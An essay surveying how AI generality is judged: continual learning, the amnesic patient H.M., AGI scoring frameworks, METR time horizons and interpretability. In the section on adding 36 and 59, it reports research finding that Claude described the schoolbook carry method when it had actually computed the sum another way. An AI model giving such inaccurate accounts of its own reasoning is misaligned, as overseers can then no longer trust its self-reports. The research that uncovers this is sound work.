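The best-known version of the argument against today's models comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which he found impressive, but they never improved. His human editors have become extremely good because they noticed many small things about what he and his audience like. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they learn from their failures and build up knowledge of the job, and less because of raw intelligence.

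He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A pupil tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong. The next pupil has to read the notes and play Charlie Parker on the first try. No pupil learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

Patel admits that models learn within a conversation. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. By the end of the session, the model had lost everything it had learned. Some tools summarize a long session so that work can continue. But Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

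In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day, so it would not pay to build a training programme for each. He also points out that AI companies spend heavily on teaching models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he thinks would be pointless if the models were about to start learning on the job. The companies might answer that it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for the many skills that are specific to one company.

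The models' inability to keep learning disqualifies them if AGI means being able to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work completely, as Patel suggests. But he doesn't deny that they are intelligent, and in the earlier essay he calls what they have "baby general intelligence". His complaint is mainly about which tasks they can do and how well. He compares them to a human editor after six months in the job, a standard a machine could meet without having a memory like ours.

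Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who commented on Patel's essay, thinks models differ from people in degree. He says people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that a developer could train a model similarly. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but they are improving at both. He adds that ordinary extra training would probably solve the podcast tasks, and that in many other jobs models fail for different reasons, such as getting confused. If he is right, models learn slowly on the job but do not lack some special faculty.

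How much a model matters to the economy is a separate question from how general it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Transformer, says models would transform the world even if they stayed at current levels and never learned continually. That may be true, but electricity also transformed the world without being intelligent. A model that doesn't keep learning is best suited to jobs where each case comes with all the information needed, such as translating a contract. It is poorly suited to being a family doctor, because much of what a doctor needs to know about a patient comes from years of seeing that patient.

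### Henry Molaison

Some people have been unable to remember what they learned from one day to the next. The most famous is Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27 and disabled by epilepsy, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the inner temporal lobe on each side of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that ten months after his family moved house, Molaison still did not know the new address. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten.

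His measured intelligence did not decline after the operation. He scored 112 on an IQ test in 1955, up from 104 before the operation, perhaps because he was less drowsy. A large set of tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored 67 on a memory scale where the average is about 100. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 in his early seventies. Scoville and Milner also tested a doctor with similar damage, whose IQ was 122. After six weeks in the hospital, the doctor believed he had arrived the night before.

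These results surprised scientists, most of whom had thought that memory was closely tied to perception and intellect (Squire and Wixted, 2011). The case also counts against the strongest form of the argument about AI, that lasting learning is necessary for any general intelligence. If that were true, Molaison's surgery would have left him without general intelligence, and hardly anyone who met him would have said it had.

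But his normal IQ score could not reveal much of what was wrong with him, because each question on an IQ test is self-contained and the whole test is over in an hour or two. He could not be trusted to find his own way home, and he would certainly have failed as Patel's editor, since he would have needed the same instructions every morning. He could still reason about almost anything somebody put in front of him, but there were many things he could no longer learn.

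Like Molaison, a language model learned a great deal and then lost the ability to add to what it knew. But Molaison had spent 27 years learning as people do, using the ability he later lost. His case therefore doesn't show whether someone could become generally intelligent without that ability.

People who lost part of this ability as babies provide better evidence on that question. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews a study of 18 people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. Their average IQ was 95 and their average memory score was 61. They forgot birthday parties, messages and lessons, yet grew up with normal vocabulary and general knowledge. So people can develop normal intelligence with very little memory for events. However, these children kept learning facts, which a deployed model does not do. Part of the hippocampus also survived.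 *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports that in three well-known cases the hippocampus was between 43 and 61 per cent of normal size, although a loss of about 40 per cent may already mean that almost no working cells remain.

Molaison had not stopped learning completely either. Over three days of practice, he became faster and more accurate at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he did not remember having done it before. He could still do it almost a year after a later round of practice. He could also draw an accurate floor plan of a house that his family moved into five years after the operation, presumably because he had walked through it thousands of times. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that researchers explained the star task to him again each time, so his skill depended partly on knowledge he could put into words. A model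 can also receive the same instructions every day, but its weights don't change with practice, so it gets no better at following them.

Molaison's fellow patients with severe memory loss could remember a three-digit number for several minutes, but only if nobody distracted them. A model does much better in this respect, because it can keep whole books in its input while it works on something else.

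### Notes, retraining and pooled lessons

People take notes too, but they rarely depend on them for everything they have learned since leaving school. Unlike memories, notes don't fade, and their owner can check them, correct them or give someone else a copy. But the writer has to guess what will matter later. A searchable record also helps only if the system searches for the right thing, whereas a person may be reminded of something she wasn't looking for.

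The saxophone comparison makes notes look less useful than they are. Its pupils have never played, but a model reading an editor's notes has already read an enormous amount of edited prose. It is more like an experienced saxophonist, who would get more out of notes. Still, there is some evidence that notes lose information. GPT-6 Astra did much worse at the ARC-AGI-3 games with only its own notes than when it also kept its earlier reasoning. The second setup also condensed long records, so a condensed record can be enough for a game, but months of office work would be a much harder test.

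Developers could also collect a model's experience at work and retrain it in batches. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, has a company do this every week and eventually every day, according to a comment by one of its writers on Patel's essay. A model that kept notes during the day and was retrained at night would have a fast store and a slow one, a little like the hippocampus and the cortex. But someone would have to decide which of the day's events were lessons and which were mistakes, then check that the new version had not forgotten anything.

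Copies of a model can already pool what they learn in training. Patel relays a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that copies might also each do a job, then send what they learned to a central "hive mind" model to be combined. One system could then learn from every job in the economy at once. No human career provides experience on that scale, and the advantage would be huge for rare events. A thousand copies in a thousand hospitals might see a disease that a single doctor would never encounter.

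However, some lessons should not be shared among all copies of a model. One laboratory's slides look different from another's, so a lesson from one may not apply to the other, and one client's secrets should not reach its competitors. If two firms want opposite things, a model trained on pooled lessons has to keep track of which firm wants what, or it will serve both badly. Pooled lessons may also arrive too late to help the copy working on the problem today.

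It is also not always clear who has learned. When a hospital changes its guidelines after one doctor's mistake, the hospital has learned something, but a colleague who hasn't read the new guidelines has not. Similarly, if engineers use records from a thousand copies of a model to train a better successor, the company has learned, but the older copies are unchanged. Whether a system that pools records this way passes a test of continual learning depends on whether we judge one model, a model with its notes, or a whole line of models and the people who train them.

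### Research in 2025 and 2026

Several research groups have tried to build lasting learning into the model itself. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The small network changes its own weights during use when it receives surprising input. In November 2025, Google introduced Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve old information. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard language models on several benchmarks.

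HOPE has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 1 per cent as many as GPT-3. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, whether his results were enough for continual learning, he said they might be but he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He said people still have to supply the training data in neat packages, whereas a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings.

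Other researchers, including Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) in *CRAFT*, leave the model's weights alone and train small adjustments to the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Tasks that alter the model's answers in similar ways share an adjustment, so learning one can help with another. While the model learns a new task, a penalty grows as its behaviour moves away from what the shared adjustment produced before. Each task also gets a small adjustment of its own in the deepest layers, and later tasks cannot overwrite that adjustment. Across several benchmarks and model sizes, Hossen and colleagues report better overall performance and less forgetting than strong methods based on LoRA, with little difference when the order of the tasks changed. This is progress against forgetting, but the method still learns one prepared task after another, so it leaves Liu's other problem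 unsolved.

Predictions differ widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. In May 2026, Hossen and colleagues still described catastrophic forgetting as a frequent result of training on one task after another. AI companies may have better methods that they have not published.

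### How to test for it

Researchers can measure forgetting by testing a system on an old task before and after it learns a new one. A drop from 90 to 60 per cent counts as 30 points of forgetting. A frozen model shows no forgetting because it never learns anything new, so researchers also have to measure how much a system improves on new tasks.

A better test would give a machine and a newly hired person the same job for six months, with the same instructions and corrections, and compare how much each improves. The test should include cases that the notes don't mention, since a lesson is more useful if it carries over to them. It should also include exceptions to what usually happens. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe Jon, one of the people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth. He once had to climb 171 steps out of a London underground station because the lift was broken, but when he reached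 their laboratory, he said he had taken the lift, and explained, "I always take the lift!" His answer was sensible given his general knowledge, but false. A model can often answer from general knowledge too, so questions about typical cases would not show whether it remembered anything.

Patel's evidence is his own experience with a few tools, which is useful but is not a trial of this kind. If a machine with notes improved as much as the new employee, its notes would be serving as memory in that work. The machine would depend on them much as a person depends on a hippocampus, so that dependence would not count against it. If the machine were no better after six months than on its first day, it could still be general over the many tasks that fit into one sitting, but not over human work as a whole, because so much of that work depends on what people learn while doing it.

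## How are human and machine abilities compared side by side?

Giving a machine and a new employee the same job for six months would compare them only at that job. Researchers who want a broader comparison have to choose the tests, and their choice can decide the result. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, test-takers work out which shape completes a pattern. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models do worse than most people when they see the puzzles as images. When they get the same puzzles as written descriptions, the top models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Both results are sound, but researchers have to decide whether a reasoning test should also test vision.

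Comparing humans with machines involves decisions that are easy to overlook. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Whoever fills in these details largely determines which systems qualify.

### A score out of 100

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities comes from more than a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. It has the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering a list, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this model.

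Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used this model in *A Definition of AGI* to turn an informal definition into a score. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities based on the model and gave each one 10 per cent of the total, with a score of 100 per cent counting as AGI. They started from humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. They prefer to test abilities separately because a system can get through a broader task by using a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a system with no lasting memory can keep a whole project in its input.

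The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
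| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point rise came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. These findings date from October 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable score for a later one.

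To test long-term memory storage, a tester gives the system something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number, a made-up cipher or an instruction always to use the Oxford comma. After two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, the tester checks what the system remembers in a new session, so that it can't reread text still in its input. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes is bound to fail. A score of zero therefore confirms how these models work more than it measures how good their memory is.

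Other results depend on where the pass mark is set. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues award one point for fewer than 15 errors, and GPT-5 didn't get it. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that GPT-5 sorted 83 per cent of cards correctly on an easy version and completed six rules. At that rate, it would make about 11 errors on a 64-card deck and pass, or about 21 on a 128-card deck and fail. The two groups may also have presented the cards differently.

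### Why superhuman recall earns only 10 points

Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a model whose recall was a hundred times better than a person's would get the same 10 as a person who met the standard.

Each ability has smaller caps within it. Science is worth 2 points, which a system earns by getting the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in the AP exams, which American secondary school students take. A top mark in the third subject earns nothing extra. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing for appreciable knowledge of science rather than knowledge of every subject. They want to compare a machine with what well-educated individuals can often do, not with the combined knowledge of all such people.

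Capping the points for each skill can hide how far a machine outperforms people. Khoja and Hiscott say that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but each of these skills earned it only one point on the speed test. It got nothing for the other seven parts, which include reacting to a signal, comparing two items and moving a mouse pointer. Anyone who saw only its score of 3 out of 10 would think that GPT-5 was slow.

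Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott defend this approach, arguing that we should judge how close a machine is to AGI by where it still falls short rather than where it excels. That makes sense if the question is whether a machine has every ability that a person has, because better recall can't make up for an inability to see. But a capped score can't show how far a machine surpasses people, so GPT-5's 57 per cent doesn't mean that it is about half as capable as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as narrower than well-educated humans overall but far smarter at some specific tasks.

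Capping a machine's scores at the human level makes human performance the standard. This suits a definition of "human-level" better than a description of what a machine can do. An employer choosing between a person and a machine, for example, would want to know about the machine's superhuman recall, which a capped score leaves out.

### Averages and weak links

Suppose a system scores 10 out of 10 in seven areas, 5 in two and 0 in one. Its average is 80 per cent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. Its lowest score is also 0. The same test results can therefore make the system look close to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how the scores are combined.

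The next table shows what happens if the system improves only in its worst area. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does.

| Score in the worst area | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 out of 10 | 81% | 69% | 48% | 10% |
| 5 out of 10 | 85% | 81% | 77% | 50% |

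Going from 0 to 1 adds one point to the average and 69 to the geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it assumes that strength in one area can make up for failure in another. All of these measures belong to one family,

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ( (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n* )<sup>1/*p*</sup>

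where the *s* values are the scores for the *n* areas. Setting *p* to 1 gives the average and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7.

These figures depend on how Fourati treats a score of zero. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a mean of 16 per cent. Using a thousandth would give about 31 per cent, yet no memory test could measure the difference between a thousandth and a millionth of a good memory. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and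 a mean of ten abilities are different quantities.

The better argument for a strict measure is that abilities depend on one another. Someone who can't hold three facts in mind will struggle to reason about them, however logical she is. But the strictest measures, the geometric mean and the minimum, give absurd results for people. Both would put the general intelligence of an adult blind from birth at 0, because she would score 0 for visual processing. Henry Molaison would have scored close to 0 for storing new memories, although his IQ was above average.

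An average score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, so they recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total.

Majumdar said that the better of his two measures depends on the use. The minimum suits jobs that need every ability at once, and the average suits a collection of separate jobs that each need only one. Choosing a formula therefore requires an assumption about the tasks, and we cannot determine from psychology alone which assumption is right.

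Choosing the areas and their weights raises the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability the same weight to reward breadth, but accept that other weights would be reasonable. They left out touch and movement to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors, but visual and auditory processing make up a fifth of their total. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same model of human abilities but gives sensory and motor skills half of the total, so a system with full marks for every kind of thinking and none for sensing or moving would score 50 per cent. Neither set of weights is neutral, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

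The statistical method used to convert answers into a score can change the result. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gave eight models IQ scores by two methods that psychologists use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 121 by one and 81 by the other. In a person, the first score would be very bright and the second well below average. Claude Opus 4.1 got 115 by both. All of Claude's answers were valid but only 80 per cent of Gemini's were, so the gap between Gemini's scores may come from how each method treats invalid answers. Whatever the cause, we can learn little about Gemini from an IQ calculated this way.

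### Which people?

The well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is closer to an ideal than to a typical graduate. They say a score of 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test. A historian who has forgotten her calculus would lose up to 2 points, and a chemist who can't keep a beat would lose 1. The top mark in an AP exam often puts a student in the top fifth of those who sit it, most of whom have studied the subject for a year. Very few adults would reach that level in everything.

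That person is also likely to be American. The test is in English, and the questions about culture include ones about the name of the US president and whether the US economy has been in recession. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

Other comparisons do not test any people. Many benchmarks for common sense and social understanding have an answer key written by their designers or by hired annotators, and researchers call a model human-level if it agrees with the key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked the keys of nine such benchmarks in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 questions from each and had 117 people rate the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the participants agreed with the key 69.7 per cent of the time.

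On a benchmark for recognising supportive remarks, people agreed with the answer key only 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For example, the key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average rating of 69 out of 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model would lose marks for answering such a question as most people do, and could get full marks only by matching the judgement of whoever wrote the key.

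Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which people can reasonably disagree, such as humour and morality, so the result doesn't apply to mathematics. Where opinions differ, they recommend comparing a model's answers with the whole range of human answers instead of a single correct one.

### A profile instead of a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing machines with a sample of real people. They argue that earlier attempts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked a robust comparison with human performance. Shane Legg, one of the DeepMind researchers, had earlier helped devise a formula for intelligence that doesn't refer to humans.

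Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and should include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. Testers would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including instructions and tools, and calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentages, one for each faculty, without anyone having to decide how to weigh memory against reasoning.

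The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it must have completed secondary school or the equivalent. Burnell and colleagues wanted to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how a system would perform in real situations, which often require knowledge people gain through education. This standard is lower than mastery of everything, but it still excludes many people whose intelligence nobody doubts, including everyone who never had the chance to finish school.

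Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample and would probably do well in many real-world situations. It would beat at least half the sample on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities correlate, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still far below half. Such a system would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people. Nearly everyone might still beat it on at least one faculty, because by the same calculation it might beat as few as one person in 1,024 on all ten.

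A system could also score above the median and still have serious gaps. Each faculty score combines several tasks, and the simplest way to do that is to average them. Suppose the median person scores 60 for remembering facts, 60 for remembering events, and 60 for memory overall. A model that scores 100 for facts and 30 for events averages 65, so it is above the median for memory even though it is much worse than the median person at remembering events. The profile avoids averaging across faculties, but averaging within a faculty can still hide a weakness.

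Matching the median adult would not show that a system could do skilled work such as flying an airliner, which the median adult can't do. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers have yet to establish how closely the faculties relate to real-life performance, and that anyone deploying a system should test it on the work it will do. A low score is more informative because, they say, a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They would not draw a firm conclusion even if a system scored in the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no sample captures everything people can do.

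Percentages also don't show how far a system exceeds human ability. A system that remembers slightly more than the best person in the sample and one that remembers a hundred times more both beat 100 per cent of the sample. The profile leaves out some machine abilities altogether. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and expect that they will have to revise their list as machines develop more abilities that people lack.

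Burnell and colleagues care about what a system achieves, not how, so they test the whole system, including any built-in tools. A chatbot that saves notes between conversations might earn credit for memory under this framework. It might earn none under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, which require testers to switch off external tools, if saved notes count as one. Burnell and colleagues admit that their choice has drawbacks. A system that looks up a historical date is showing that it can search, not that it can remember, and giving a person a calculator would seem to make her more intelligent. They say the people in the sample should at least have the same tools as the machine.

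The framework is still a plan. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It also comes from a company that builds the systems it would assess. Aguilera Briones argues that this affects whether the public should rely on a standard, though it doesn't make the standard wrong. Burnell and colleagues want independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results. Auditors could catch a biased score, but the company would still have chosen which faculties to test and which people to compare the systems with.

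### Measuring tasks by how long people need

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares machines with people by using the time people need for a task, rather than by scoring human abilities. Its measure, the time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how long skilled people took to complete them. They had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time increases. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its fitted chance of success is 50 per cent.

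Suppose a model succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours, and 10 per cent of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is two hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length here is how long people take, not how long the model can work, and the model may finish a two-hour task in five minutes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with shorter tasks, since it still fails one in ten of those that take people 15 minutes.

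METR uses human completion times to measure the length of tasks, not to set a level that machines must reach. The results still depend on which people are timed. If METR had timed workers who were half as fast, every task would count as twice as long, and every model's time horizon would double without any model having improved. The rate of progress would look the same because all the figures would double together.

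The time a person needs for a task can be a good guide to its difficulty for a machine when long tasks are chains of short steps. If each step takes a person one minute, and a model gets 99 per cent of steps right but can't correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, so its time horizon is a little over an hour. If it makes half as many mistakes, its time horizon doubles.

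But a task can also take people a long time for reasons that don't matter to a machine. Copying out a long novel by hand takes weeks, and a computer does it in an instant. A proof may take a mathematician a month because she has to find one obscure theorem, which a model may recall. Other tasks are quick for people but hard for models. People can usually see at once whether a video shows something physically impossible, but Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on a test of this. A time horizon of hours on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on visual tasks that take people seconds. The time horizon is an average over the tasks METR chose, and a different selection could give the same model a very different one.

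In 2026, AI models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

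Researchers can locate the point where a model fails half the time only if they have enough tasks that it fails. When it succeeds at nearly everything, they have to extend the curve into a range where they have few or no results, and one lucky success can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would solve this, but having three people each do 100 tasks that take 40 hours would require 12,000 hours of skilled work. The limit in 2026 therefore came from the test and doesn't show how much further the models could go.

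Another approach rates tasks on several scales of what they demand, instead of a single scale of time. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 sets of criteria for rating how much a question requires abilities such as reasoning, or knowledge of a particular field. They applied these to 63 tasks and 15 language models. They then used each model's success rate at each level of demand to profile its abilities and predict how it would do on new questions.

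The scales rate the question rather than whoever answers it, so in principle they could apply to both people and machines. They also have no fixed upper limit. A system with superhuman knowledge could keep earning higher knowledge scores as long as somebody could write questions hard enough to make it fail. But people chose the 18 scales and decided what counts as demanding. If a task seems easy to them, such as noticing that a falling cup has gone through a table, it could get a low rating even though a machine fails it.

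## Does it count if the machine does it differently?

A test score usually shows whether a machine got the right answers, but not how it got them. Two machines with the same score may work in very different ways, and one may fail as soon as the questions change. Some critics also hold that a machine has an ability only if it works the way people do, so they judge its method by a human standard.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence from performance, defining competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition lets them apply the word to a machine without implying that it knows things as a person does. They use the distinction to describe two mistakes that researchers make about language models. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a successful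 method because it differs from the one people use.

### Failures with an incidental cause

A researcher can test a model's grammar by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which sentence is better. The researcher can also check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and the psychologist Michael Frank compared the two methods in 2024 and found that models often did better on the second. Like small children, some models could evidently follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer a question about it.

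Unequal instructions can have a similar effect. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input, the models matched or outperformed people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

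Some models fail because they are given too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as its developers allow. The developers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big, with the name of that thing left blank. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

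A network may also contain a good method but still make mistakes because something else interferes with it. In experiments on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, networks first memorised answers and then developed a general method. The memorised answers kept causing mistakes on new sums until further training removed them.

Defenders of a model could use this reasoning to excuse any failure, so it needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as incidental only if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. In practice, somebody should be able to name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and see the model succeed. An employer may not care about the distinction, because a model that cannot show an ability it has is useless until somebody removes the obstacle.

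### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake mechanistic chauvinism. Using addition as an example, they say that a model that has learned a general method of adding can add, even if people use a different method.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

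When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached its answer, it described the method schoolchildren use, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic had wanted to know whether Claude actually takes the steps it writes out, and in this case the researchers had traced a different method. Claude's description probably came from the many explanations of addition in its training text.

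The two-route method is unusual, but it isn't obviously worse than ours. People estimate too, and they know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used the same machinery for adding in quite different settings, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The model could not have used a list of memorised sums that way.

Lindsey and colleagues test whether a step they have found in a model's computation is real by changing it. Claude correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. It also had a memorised shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, which worked alongside the longer route. A model may therefore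 both reason and remember, even when producing a single answer.

These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the cases they published are ones that worked. They also trace the steps in a simplified copy of the model, then test the results on the original. For most answers, nobody knows what method a model used.

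### Block's table and Clever Hans

The opposite danger is that a machine can get the right answers by a method that deserves no credit. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a giant list. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Whenever the questioner types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would sound like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

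Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He did not require the system to work as people do. He would have counted a Martian as intelligent even if it thought quite differently from us, provided that its thinking involved somewhat rich processing. Looking up a line does not involve such processing.

A table of memorised sums is easier to expose than Block's table. One that covers every pair of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries but can't be used to add 136 and 259, so Millière and Rathkopf deny that it has competence. Block's table contains an answer to anything that can come up within the hour, so no test of that length can expose it.

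It could never exist, however. If a questioner has a choice of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, the table needs about 10<sup>30</sup> replies for ten turns. For 27 turns, it needs 10<sup>81</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3 had fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> weights. A real machine that copes with long and varied questioning can't store that many replies, so it must be doing more than looking up whole conversations. It could still be combining many memorised fragments with a few tricks, and researchers have to find out how much questioning it could handle that way.

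In 1904, people hailed Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, as the first thinking animal. Using a single trick, he tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and appeared to read clocks, recognise playing cards and identify the composers of pieces of music. Observers suspected his trainer of giving him the answers, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry that year judged his abilities genuine.

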